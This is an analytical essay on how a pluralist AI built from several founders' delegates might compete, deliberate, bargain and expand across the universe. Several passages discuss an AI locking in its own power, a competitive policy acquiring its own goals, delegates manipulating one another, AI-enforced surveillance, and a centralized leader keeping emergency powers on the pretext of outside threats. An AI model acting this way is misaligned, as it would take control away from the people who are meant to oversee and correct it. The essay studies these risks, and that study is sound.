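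Ngo's last reason is a "generational contract". If every generation of agents has to fight simpler and more powerful successors, they all lose. The powerful could instead spend some of their resources on the values of their weaker predecessors, who would then have less reason to resist them. Even an agent with simple goals might accept this, because it could be in the weaker position later. The contract looks least secure where it would matter most, with an AI that expects to lock in its own power. That AI has no successors to worry about, so it would need some other reason to honour what earlier generations agreed.

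The reader who doubted the argument from the size of the universe thought a better reason for optimism was that complicated goals may add very little overhead. An instruction to keep humans alive and later give them back the resources is short, yet it refers indirectly to everything humans want. The reader admitted that the instruction hides some complexity, since an AI would have to interpret words such as "alive" and "give back". But an AI launching space probes would not have to settle what the resources are ultimately for.

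If this is right, a pluralist system does not have to simplify its values to compete. It could give a simple task to the part that competes and let the delegates keep arguing elsewhere.

### Pausing competition or decoupling it

Christiano has explored this idea for human societies. Deliberation here includes working out what we want, learning about the world and resolving disagreements, while competition includes making money, political manoeuvring and war. Competition pushes people to rely on whichever AI is available first and to adopt whatever ideas spread most easily, and Christiano would like to keep these pressures from determining what people come to value.

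One solution is to pause competition until everyone has finished deliberating. All parties would have to pause together, since a pluralist AI that paused on its own would fall behind. They would have to stop both fighting and any economic development that could later give one of them an advantage. A long pause could also shift the balance of power, for example by making a lead in AI or weapons less valuable, so those in the lead might refuse. Christiano considers the idea uncertain and too distant to rely on, though he does not dismiss it.

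The alternative is decoupling, which means keeping the outcome of deliberation independent of the competition happening at the same time. Capable AIs would earn money, keep people safe and fight if necessary. Once people knew what they wanted, they would tell the AIs how to use the influence the AIs had gathered. This relies on the strategy-stealing assumption, because the AIs must be able to gather influence about as well as a rival whose goals are already fixed.

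Christiano notes that without AI, people can separate deliberation from competition only to a limited extent. People who compete for years before thinking about their values will have changed by then, and their values may have changed too. If AIs did the competing, people could stay out of it almost entirely.

Deliberation would still use some resources, and the way the system budgets for it makes a large difference. Suppose a pluralist system and its rival both start with 100 units, and both reinvest everything except what the pluralist system spends on deliberation. If the delegates always take 5% of the system's resources, they create a lasting drag on growth. If they set aside 5 units once and never take more, the other 95 grow as fast as the rival's resources. After n doublings, the system has

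95 × 2ⁿ + 5

while its rival has 100 × 2ⁿ, so its relative size settles at 95%. The delegates should therefore fix the size of their budget instead of claiming a share of everything. A fixed budget may well be enough, since questions about values do not become twice as hard each time the system doubles its number of factories.

### How a pluralist AI could do both

A merged AI could apply Christiano's idea in four steps:

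1. Before any contest becomes urgent, the delegates list the things that all of them could use later, such as energy, money and computing power. They also agree on what the system may not do to get them.
2. They build a competitive policy, a set of rules and AI agents that gathers these resources and defends the system without asking the delegates first.
3. When the policy meets a decision that would favour some delegates' values over others', it refers the decision back to them. If there is no time, it follows a default that they chose in advance.
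4. On fixed dates, the delegates decide whether to renew the policy's authority and whether to use any of the resources yet.

The third step requires a way to recognize decisions that favour some values over others. One test is whether every delegate would choose the same option if it controlled the whole system.

| Decision | Can the common policy make it? |
|---|---|
| Fixing a security flaw | Yes, because every delegate loses if a rival breaks in |
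| Buying chips or power stations | Usually, because any delegate could use them later |
| Taking a large risk to grow faster | Only within agreed limits, because delegates differ in how much risk they accept |
| Deceiving a rival | Not if one founder's values forbid it |
| Burning a galaxy for fuel | Not if a delegate wants the galaxy for something else |
| Designing the AIs that will run a distant branch | No, because their values will affect everything the branch does |

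An instruction to gather as many resources as possible favours some attitudes to risk over others. Suppose a plan has an equal chance of tripling the system's resources or losing them all. A delegate with linear values would accept it, because it raises expected resources by 50%. A delegate that values resources by their square root would refuse, because it would value the gamble only 87% as much as the resources the system already has. If the founders tell the policy to maximize expected resources, they settle this disagreement in advance in favour of the first delegate.

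The same is true of timing. A founder who wants to relieve poverty today loses something whenever the policy reinvests its entire income, while a founder who cares about the distant future loses nothing. The system could pay the impatient founder's delegate a regular allowance, but an allowance that grew with the system would also slow its growth.

In some cases the policy could act first and the delegates could settle the difference later. Suppose it has an hour to claim one of two asteroids, and the richer one contains ore that suits only paperclips. It could claim that asteroid and credit the thumbtack delegate with a share of some later gain, so the delegates wouldn't have to bargain before the deadline. This works for losses that one delegate can compensate another for, but not for prohibitions, because a delegate whose values forbid killing would not accept extra computing power in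 exchange for a death.

The defaults for urgent decisions need similar care. A rule that chooses the most reversible option would suit most delegates, because it leaves them room to negotiate afterwards. But it could be dangerous if a rival knew that the system always avoided irreversible moves under time pressure. The delegates might do better to preapprove a few drastic responses to specific attacks.

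Under this design, a central policy runs the contest and the delegates still choose the goals. In the earlier model, this could bring the chance of survival close to q while letting each delegate keep most of its influence, because the policy should have no goals of its own to favour. The design works best when the contest depends mainly on money, computing power and ordinary defence. It helps least when winning requires something that one founder forbids, because deciding faster doesn't remove the prohibition.

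The delegates would also have to trust a policy that controls the system's money and weapons. If the policy acquired its own goals, it might compete with the delegates, just as Christiano worries that misaligned AIs might compete with the humans who use them. The delegates would therefore need the same protections against the policy as against an emergency leader, including expiry dates and an outside ledger.

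### Persuasion

Christiano concedes that persuasion does not fit neatly into either deliberation or competition. People learn from one another by talking and need to talk to settle their disagreements, but each side can also use the conversation to mislead the other or play on its fears. The chance to manipulate others gives each side a reason to become smarter as fast as possible, which restarts the race that people tried to keep out of their deliberations.

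Language models already influence one another's moral reasoning. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), some models changed their verdict during a moral debate and then began to use values that only their opponent had used at the start. Some values spread this way more easily than others, either because they had better arguments behind them or perhaps only because they are easier to argue for. If a delegate gave up its founder's values after a debate, the founder would not know which of these explained the change.

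Christiano suggests that the parties could deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time, before meeting again. But one of them might have turned hostile in the meantime, and the other might have no safe way to find out. They could also agree not to race ahead and not to use certain kinds of manipulation, though they would first have to define manipulation. Christiano expects the result to be messy and does not think the parties can completely separate deliberation from competition.

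A merged AI could enforce some limits more easily than a human society could. It could give every delegate the same amount of computing power for debate and record everything they said. It could also adapt Forethought's idea of consulting fresh copies. If a delegate wanted to abandon one of its founder's central values, the system could start several copies of that delegate from before the debate, present the arguments to them in different orders and ask whether they agreed with the change. Different conclusions would suggest that the order of the arguments mattered more than their content. This check would miss an argument that manipulated all the copies equally well.

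Limits of this kind would not be neutral either. Christiano notes that, in society at large, people with money for advertising benefit from being allowed to use it and may try to stop any arrangement that removes this advantage. A founder with a very persuasive delegate would have a similar reason to oppose equal computing power.

### Agreeing before the winner is known

Slow deliberation has another drawback that decoupling does not remove. The competition continues while the parties talk, and it may become clear who is winning before they agree on anything. Christiano imagines two people who would gladly have promised to treat each other with respect while neither knew who would end up with the power, but once they know, the stronger one no longer needs the promise.

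This could happen before a merger or inside one. Suppose the paperclip and thumbtack AIs are still negotiating how to divide 100 units of influence. If they never agree, one will get 90 units and the other 10, depending on whose technology turns out to matter more. Both value influence by its square root, so each would give up some expected influence to avoid the risk. The table shows which divisions both would accept as the likely winner becomes clearer.

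| Paperclip side's chance of ending up with 90 | Smallest share it would accept | Largest share the thumbtack side would let it have |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 60 |
| 75% | 63 | 78 |
| 90% | 78 | 86 |
| 100% | 90 | 90 |

The paperclip side stops accepting an even split once its chance rises above about 62%. The two can still make a deal after that, but the terms get steadily worse for the thumbtack side, and the range of acceptable deals shrinks. When the outcome is certain, neither has anything to gain from a deal. Each also has a reason to stall if it privately expects good news.

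Christiano offers some unusual ways around this but does not claim they solve it. The parties could quickly make a minimal agreement to isolate themselves from news of the competition until they had negotiated a fuller one. They could agree that, long after the contest, the winner will divide the resources according to a detailed prediction of what the parties would have agreed to without knowing the outcome. Or the winner could simulate a version of the loser that had won, and negotiate with it without knowing which of them was the real winner.

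Delegates would be easier to isolate than people, because the system controls what information reaches them. But isolation conflicts with the plan to refer difficult decisions back to them, because a delegate asked whether to sacrifice a factory could guess a lot about how the contest was going. Dividing resources according to a prediction avoids this problem, but then the loser has to trust the winner to predict honestly, or to run software that both checked beforehand.

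The simplest solution is to agree early. Christiano is concerned that having to reach a precise agreement quickly could make the parties deliberate very differently from how they would have preferred. They might divide the future according to values they would have rejected a year later. Christiano also worries about people using AI to lock in mistaken views, and so is inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment.

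An early agreement does less damage if it covers how the parties will make decisions rather than what they will decide. Ngo makes the related point that bargainers who cannot foresee every situation will find it easier to agree on a method than on an outcome for each case. The founders could settle the delegates' voting weights, the protections for minorities, the limits on the competitive policy and the rules for returning emergency powers. These terms become the hardest to negotiate once somebody is winning. Questions about what to do with the resources could stay open for much longer.

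Even a bargaining method needs a fallback in case the talks fail, and the parties may disagree about what would be fair. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* mentions research on safe Pareto improvements, which are restrictions on the parties' commitments that are guaranteed not to make any of them worse off. In one version, the parties bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war in place of a real one. Parties with different ideas of fairness can still prefer this as long as they trust the simulation, since each expects the same result with less destruction.

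The case for an early agreement is stronger if the founders are humans who want to think at human speed. Christiano had imagined them deliberating for ten years or more, but later conceded that this might not be realistic. Christiano's tentative best guess was that some people would take years or decades to decide what to do with their share, and that AIs or people working quickly would first reach agreements to protect these slower deliberators from losing too much. At METR's rate, a year of talks on those agreements would span more than three doublings, so the founders would need to finish the talks in weeks or have the agreements in place before the contest began.

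## Does the handicap matter once there is no outside competitor?

A pluralist merged AI could take its time negotiating if it had defeated its last rival or had included every major power from the start. Christiano has guessed that each year of delay in settling space would lose about a billionth of the value that humanity's descendants could achieve. At that rate, a thousand years of negotiation would lose about a millionth. By contrast, in a race where resources doubled every 3.6 months, one month of negotiation left the system at 82% of its rival's size.

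Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, gives a more general reason why a system without rivals can survive being inefficient. He imagines digital workers who give up leisure, art and perhaps even consciousness to become more productive, and who gradually crowd out everyone else. A country that protected its less productive members would fall behind countries that did not. A singleton has no outside competitors, so selection cannot eliminate it for producing less than it could. The same reasoning would apply to a singleton that spent time and computing power on negotiation.

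### What a year of delay costs

The physics supports a figure close to Christiano's. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, nothing that leaves Earth today, not even light, can reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that limit at about 16.5 billion light years, measured by where galaxies are now. The region inside it contains roughly 20 billion galaxies.

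If we measure distance in a way that factors out the expansion of space, the limit moves inward by about one light year every year. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so the share lost each year is about three times the share by which the radius shrinks:

3 × 1/16,500,000,000

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. Astronomers will still be able to see those galaxies as they were long ago, but nobody who sets out later can reach them.

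| Delay before setting out | Share of today's reachable galaxies still in reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | Only our own group of 55 |

Slower ships can reach fewer galaxies, but at any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light, a given delay loses nearly the same share of the galaxies within reach. Our own group of galaxies always stays within reach because gravity holds it together.

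*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that, in absolute terms, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion possible lives if the stars in our local supercluster could support biological humans. Bostrom still argues that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should care far more about safety than speed, because cutting the risk of extinction or a similar permanent disaster by one percentage point would be worth more than 10 million years of delay. This is consistent with the other two estimates, by which losing 1% would take 10 million years of delay (Christiano) or 50 million (Ord).

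Stars also burn fuel while the delegates negotiate, but less than 0.1% of their mass will ever leave as light, so this loss is minor if an advanced civilization can use the rest. One possible method is to drop matter into black holes, which would turn 5.7% of its mass into light.

All these figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps the same density forever. Ord notes that the measurements fit this assumption but do not yet exclude others. If the acceleration stopped, distant galaxies might stay within reach, and a system would lose even less by delaying. If dark energy grew denser, it would eventually tear apart galaxies and atoms, and a system that delayed could run out of time.

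Delay matters much more to a founder who cares mainly about people alive today. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7% of everyone alive. Bostrom accepts that someone with this view should give more weight to speed, because rapid progress might let some of today's people live long enough to benefit. The delegates could avoid most of this conflict by starting on medicine at once and leaving distant galaxies until later.

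### Delay and lasting waste

A system that wastes 5% of its resources through inconsistent decisions never gets them back. At Ord's rate, that loss is as bad as waiting 250 million years. An online encyclopedia entry named after Bostrom's paper, *Astronomical waste*, similarly distinguishes the cost of expanding late from the cost of expanding badly or not at all.

Without a rival, some handicaps that looked permanent only cause delays. A system with a 5% drag on its growth reaches the same limits slightly later. Humanity uses about 12 trillion watts, and about 45 doublings would raise that to the Sun's entire output. If each doubling took a year, a 5% drag would add a little over two years, a loss of about one part in 2 billion.

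Even without an outside competitor, the handicap matters if it makes the system's ships slower. The volume the system can reach is proportional to the cube of their speed, so ships that are 5% slower reach about 14% less volume. The delegates would do better to wait until they can build the faster ships.

They could also use spare time to reduce waste. Talking for a thousand years loses one part in 5 million, so a search of that length for a package deal that removed the 5% waste would be worthwhile if it had at least a 1 in 250,000 chance of success.

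Extra time may not prevent the waste caused by private information, though, such as the 16% of possible gains that two delegates lost when they bargained over an hour of computing time. A delegate proves its strength by waiting only if it loses something by waiting, and a patient delegate that had to give up 1% of a deal's value to be believed would need to wait about 50 million years. It could prove its strength sooner by destroying some of its own resources, but that would replace a delay with a permanent loss. Having no rival therefore removes a reason for the delegates to settle as well as a penalty for being slow.

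### Dangers that do not wait

A long negotiation does little harm only if the system survives it. Forethought cites an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of ending humanity or causing a collapse from which it never recovers. Over a thousand years, that comes to about 0.1%, which is 5,000 times the share of reachable galaxies lost to the delay. Any danger with more than a 1 in 5 billion chance per year of destroying the system therefore causes a greater expected loss than the delay does.

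An AI civilization should be much harder to destroy than ours. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly because their dust can block sunlight for years and kill the plants that people depend on. AIs could run on nuclear power and keep copies of everything important in many places. The expanding Sun will make Earth uninhabitable within a few billion years, so they would have to leave, but they would have plenty of time to plan for that.

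Attacks on computers could require a response within seconds. Forethought expects digital error correction to make it very unlikely that a virus would evolve by accident, so someone would have to design a dangerous one. It is mainly unsure whether a world with highly centralized power would be vulnerable to attacks that a more divided world could survive. An accident with a powerful weapon or a physics experiment might also leave only seconds to respond.

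A system without rivals still needs to make some decisions quickly, but every delegate agrees on most of them. No delegate wants a virus to spread, for example, so they can approve defences in advance and keep their slow procedures for questions about goals. The difficult cases are dangers that one delegate causes, because the others then have to decide quickly whether to act against that delegate.

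### Rivals from inside

A group that broke away from the merged AI could become a new competitor. Forethought argues that a "dominant institution", one with uncontested economic and military power, could prevent this cheaply. If the institution could build AIs that reliably shared its goals, it could build far more of them than there were humans or disloyal AIs, and could even assign one to watch each person. At 2022 prices, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year per person watched. If the price fell tenfold every decade, it would drop below $100 a year in three decades.

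Forethought doubts that an institution would need to go this far. It might only need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a comparable power or settling parts of space that it didn't control. The institution could prevent a revolution without preventing reform, so people could keep the right to vote for changes.

The argument is good if the threat comes from outsiders. It is weaker for a pluralist system, whose delegates have different goals and already share power. The system would need guards loyal to its decision-making rules rather than to any delegate's values. If each delegate supplied its own guards, the system would be like an army whose units answer to rival politicians.

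Competition could also return inside the system without anyone breaking the rules. Suppose two delegates each control half of its resources. One reinvests everything, and the other spends enough on deliberation to slow its growth by 5%. By the time the first has doubled its resources 20 times, the second has doubled its own 19 times, and its share has fallen from a half to a third. If votes depend on resources, the delegate that deliberates less gradually takes over, just as an outside rival would have done.

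Bostrom similarly argues that any singleton, even one with no outside competitors, must stop internal developments from overturning its constitution. He doubts that it could prevent every dangerous kind of agent from arising without banning experiments and freezing society. It could instead tax the most aggressive types and subsidize the ones it wants to protect. A pluralist AI could more simply make each delegate's voting weight independent of how fast that delegate's resources grow.

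### Rivals from other stars

Even if the merged AI controlled its own territory, aliens could still arrive. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates that expanding alien civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

Hanson and colleagues start from the puzzle that humans seem to have appeared very early. Many stars will last for trillions of years, so most civilizations should arise long after ours, unless something stops them. Expanding aliens would stop them by filling the universe first. Hanson and colleagues estimate how quickly such civilizations appear by treating the present as a typical starting date for one. They infer that the aliens expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, because slower ones would probably be visible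 by now. Nobody has seen such a civilization, and the estimates depend heavily on these assumptions. Forethought, drawing on other work, expects us to wait billions of years before we see one.

If Hanson and colleagues are right, each civilization will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, at most 0.15% of those within Ord's limit. We would also lose a larger share of our galaxies by delaying. Suppose that aliens are approaching from all directions as fast as we expand, and that we would meet them after 200 million to 2 billion years. Starting a year later would move the meeting point toward us by half a year's travel. Ignoring the expansion of space, we would lose between one part in 1.3 billion and one part in 130 million of our galaxies for each year of delay, roughly 4 to 40 times Ord's figure. A thousand years of negotiation would still lose us less than a hundred-thousandth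 of them.

Seeing the aliens first would give us less warning than their distance suggests. The physicist S. Jay Olson modelled this in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2017). Suppose we see aliens 3 billion light years away just as they appear to begin expanding at 90% of the speed of light. By the time that light reaches us, they have already covered 90% of the distance. If we set out at once at the same speed, we would meet them only 150 million light years from home. Waiting a thousand years before setting out would bring that boundary only about 450 light years closer.

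In Olson's model, faster ships help the latecomer only up to a point. If both sides have the same technology, a higher top speed also lets the earlier civilization take more territory before anyone sees it. Two visible civilizations can trap a third between them. If both are 3 billion light years away and 90 degrees apart in the sky, this happens when everyone can travel faster than about 76% of the speed of light.

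The model assumes that each side keeps whatever it reaches first. If attackers could take occupied galaxies, the aliens' strength at first contact would matter much more than a few thousand years of delay. A fixed-objective alien civilization might also react faster in a war. The pluralist AI would have a very long time to prepare its defences, but it could not know how strong the aliens were.

Forethought points out that after about 150 billion years, an institution that controlled its own cluster of galaxies would never face outside interference again.

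### Negotiating across the universe

Expansion can turn a slow negotiation into an impossible one. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the furthest distance that light leaving today can travel, about 16.6 billion light years, as a budget. A ship that travels a distance R at a fraction v of the speed of light uses up R/v of the budget, because light could have gone that far in the same time. Each message between the new colony and home uses another R. The colony and its home can therefore exchange n messages, one after another, if

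R/v + nR ≤ 16.6 billion light years

From this, Olson calculates that the share of the civilization's final volume able to exchange at least n messages with home is 1/(1 + vn)³.

| Expansion speed | Can send a message home | Can send one and get a reply | Can exchange ten messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of light speed | 58% | 36% | 4% |
| 50% of light speed | 30% | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| Almost light speed | 12.5% | 4% | 0.08% |

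If a civilization expanded at almost the speed of light, seven eighths of it could never get a message back to its home galaxy. Nearer colonies could converse with home, but slowly. Colonies in NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside our own group, would be 6 million light years away and could exchange about 2,770 messages with us. Those in the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away, could exchange about 70.

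The founders could send a full set of delegates to each colony and let them negotiate there. The colonies would then make different decisions and miss some good deals with one another, as the paperclip and thumbtack delegates did on their two asteroids. Colonies billions of light years apart could never recover what they lost this way.

A fixed-objective system would be affected much less, because all its branches would apply the same formula. A pluralist system could get part of this benefit by agreeing on rules before launch. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could give every colonizing expedition a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to pass that desire on. He adds that it could postpone wide expansion until it knew how to do this reliably. Forethought adds that branches that met again later could settle their differences using a procedure both had carried from the start.

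Isolation has some advantages for a pluralist system. Suppose the thumbtack side has a 40% chance of winning any vote. If one vote decides the use of every galaxy, that side has a 60% chance of getting nothing. If 1,000 isolated colonies each hold a vote, that side will almost certainly win between 350 and 450 colonies. Ord also notes that a disaster in one isolated region cannot spread to the others, so each colony might safely have more freedom.

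Delegates may also value distant galaxies very differently. Olson considers an AI that wants resources only to protect or improve its home. A colony that can never send anything back, not even a signal, is worth nothing to such an AI. A delegate with similar goals could trade its influence over most of the universe for more influence near Earth, and both sides would gain.

The founders would need to make these deals before the ships left. Forethought gives independent expeditions in different directions as an example of lock-in, because global coordination may become impossible once they have gone. Delaying launch for a million years of talks would mean losing only 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and AI delegates could probably finish far sooner. Christiano expects so much thinking before anyone leaves the solar system that there should be ample time for such bargains, though perhaps not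 if biological humans have to take part.

### Was competition doing something useful?

Competition threatens deliberation, but it also corrects mistakes. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom lists several ways other states limit the damage when one state goes wrong, none of which would work in a bad singleton. Other states may overtake or invade the failing one. Its people can leave, its industries can adopt foreign technology, and its reformers can point to a better example abroad.

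Forethought gives two historical cases of outside pressure on a society. According to the economist Bryan Caplan, members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were visibly richer and happier. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns during its long isolation, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The second case shows that outside pressure can push a society in a direction it would not have chosen.

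Delegates in a pluralist system can object to each other's mistakes, but they might all accept the same bad idea or agree to stop discussing a difficult one. Forethought observes that an institution could keep incoherent values stable by preventing philosophical progress. A system that stagnated this way might lose ground to rivals, but if it had none, it could remain stagnant indefinitely. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might maintain a variety of societies in different regions, so that some could learn from the failures of others.

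Dai has put a stronger version of this worry to Christiano, that perhaps human deliberation has succeeded only because of competition, and few people know how to think well without it. Dai argued that today's standards of reasoning came largely from the European Enlightenment and spread by conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid being conquered or to match others' living standards. Without such pressure, standards might drift. People choose their beliefs partly to show what kind of person they are, so beliefs may change as randomly as fashions in clothes. New technology such as social media can also disrupt old habits of reasoning without anyone intending it.

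Christiano agreed that competition is an important check on deliberation and found the prospect of losing it a little frightening, but on balance still favoured separating the two. Christiano guessed that people would lose about 20% of the future's potential value by deliberating badly. Half of this loss would come from "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and competition might halve the loss from these. The other half would come from harder mistakes that competition would mostly not fix. Dai thought the total loss was probably well over 50%.

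By Christiano's estimates, competition is worth about 5% of the future's value, which is what 250 million years of delay would lose at Ord's rate. That is far more than the system would lose by thinking slowly. If Dai is right about the total loss and competition could halve it, competition would be worth more than a quarter of the future's value. Both estimates are guesses, and they differ because Christiano and Dai disagree about whether people eventually abandon bad ideas without outside pressure.

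Christiano saw little evidence that societies get permanently worse at reasoning, and noted that violence and insecure property seem essential to many of the cases where they do get worse. If so, competition may cause some of the damage that Dai expects it to prevent. Dai conceded there is no direct evidence of permanent decline, since nobody can observe the far future. But he thought standards of public debate had already declined badly in recent years.

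Dai also asked what would motivate people to think carefully once AIs did all their competing. People often argue well because they want status, allies or a better career. The question is serious for human founders with nothing left to compete for, but it may matter less for AI delegates if their designers can make them care about finding the right answer.

Christiano suggested keeping some safe forms of competition. For instance, states could compete to be good places to live without fighting wars. People could also check whether their choices would make them lose in a more competitive world, and decide whether they still endorsed those choices. A merged AI could hold internal contests in forecasting and engineering. Critch's rule, which shifts influence toward parties that predict observations well, would penalize delegates for false beliefs. It would not help much with mistaken values,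 since a delegate doesn't need good values to predict accurately.

Christiano thought the main danger behind the easy failures was that people would lock in a mistaken view. A slow pluralist system could reduce this danger by making permanent decisions especially hard to approve. It loses almost nothing with each extra year of talks, but an irreversible mistake could lose it most of what it stood to gain.

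### After a centralized victory

Delay does little harm once the contest is over, but this helps a pluralist system only if it is still pluralist by then. If its delegates gave a leader power in order to win, they would need the leader to return that power when no outside force could compel it to do so.

The leader could end up with a permanent dictatorship without planning one. Forethought describes a gradual form of lock-in, in which a ruling group might first secure its position for a few decades and then use that time to secure the next few centuries. The group might not know at the start which values it wanted to preserve. Much of the work comes at the beginning, in setting up central enforcement and reliable ways to check the AIs that run the government. Making the system far more stable after that may take little extra work. A leader who had just won a long contest would probably have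 built most of this already, for defence.

A pluralist singleton could centralize at any time, but might then never change back. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of falling under one delegate's permanent control, it has only about a 37% chance of still being plural after 10,000 years. Over the same period, it would lose one part in 500,000 to delay. The founders should therefore worry much more about whether one delegate can take permanent control than about how long the delegates negotiate.

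Permanent centralization would do less harm if careful thinkers eventually agreed about values, whatever values they started with. Forethought does not rule this out. A leader that kept an open mind might then reach the conclusions the delegates would have reached. But the leader would have to allow arguments that could change its mind, and it could use its power to forbid them.

A leader with no rivals left would find it hard to claim it had no time to consult the other delegates. It might instead say it needed its powers to guard against breakaway groups or aliens. The delegates could check for breakaway groups by inspecting the system's own territory, but they could not rule out aliens, who might still arrive hundreds of millions of years later.
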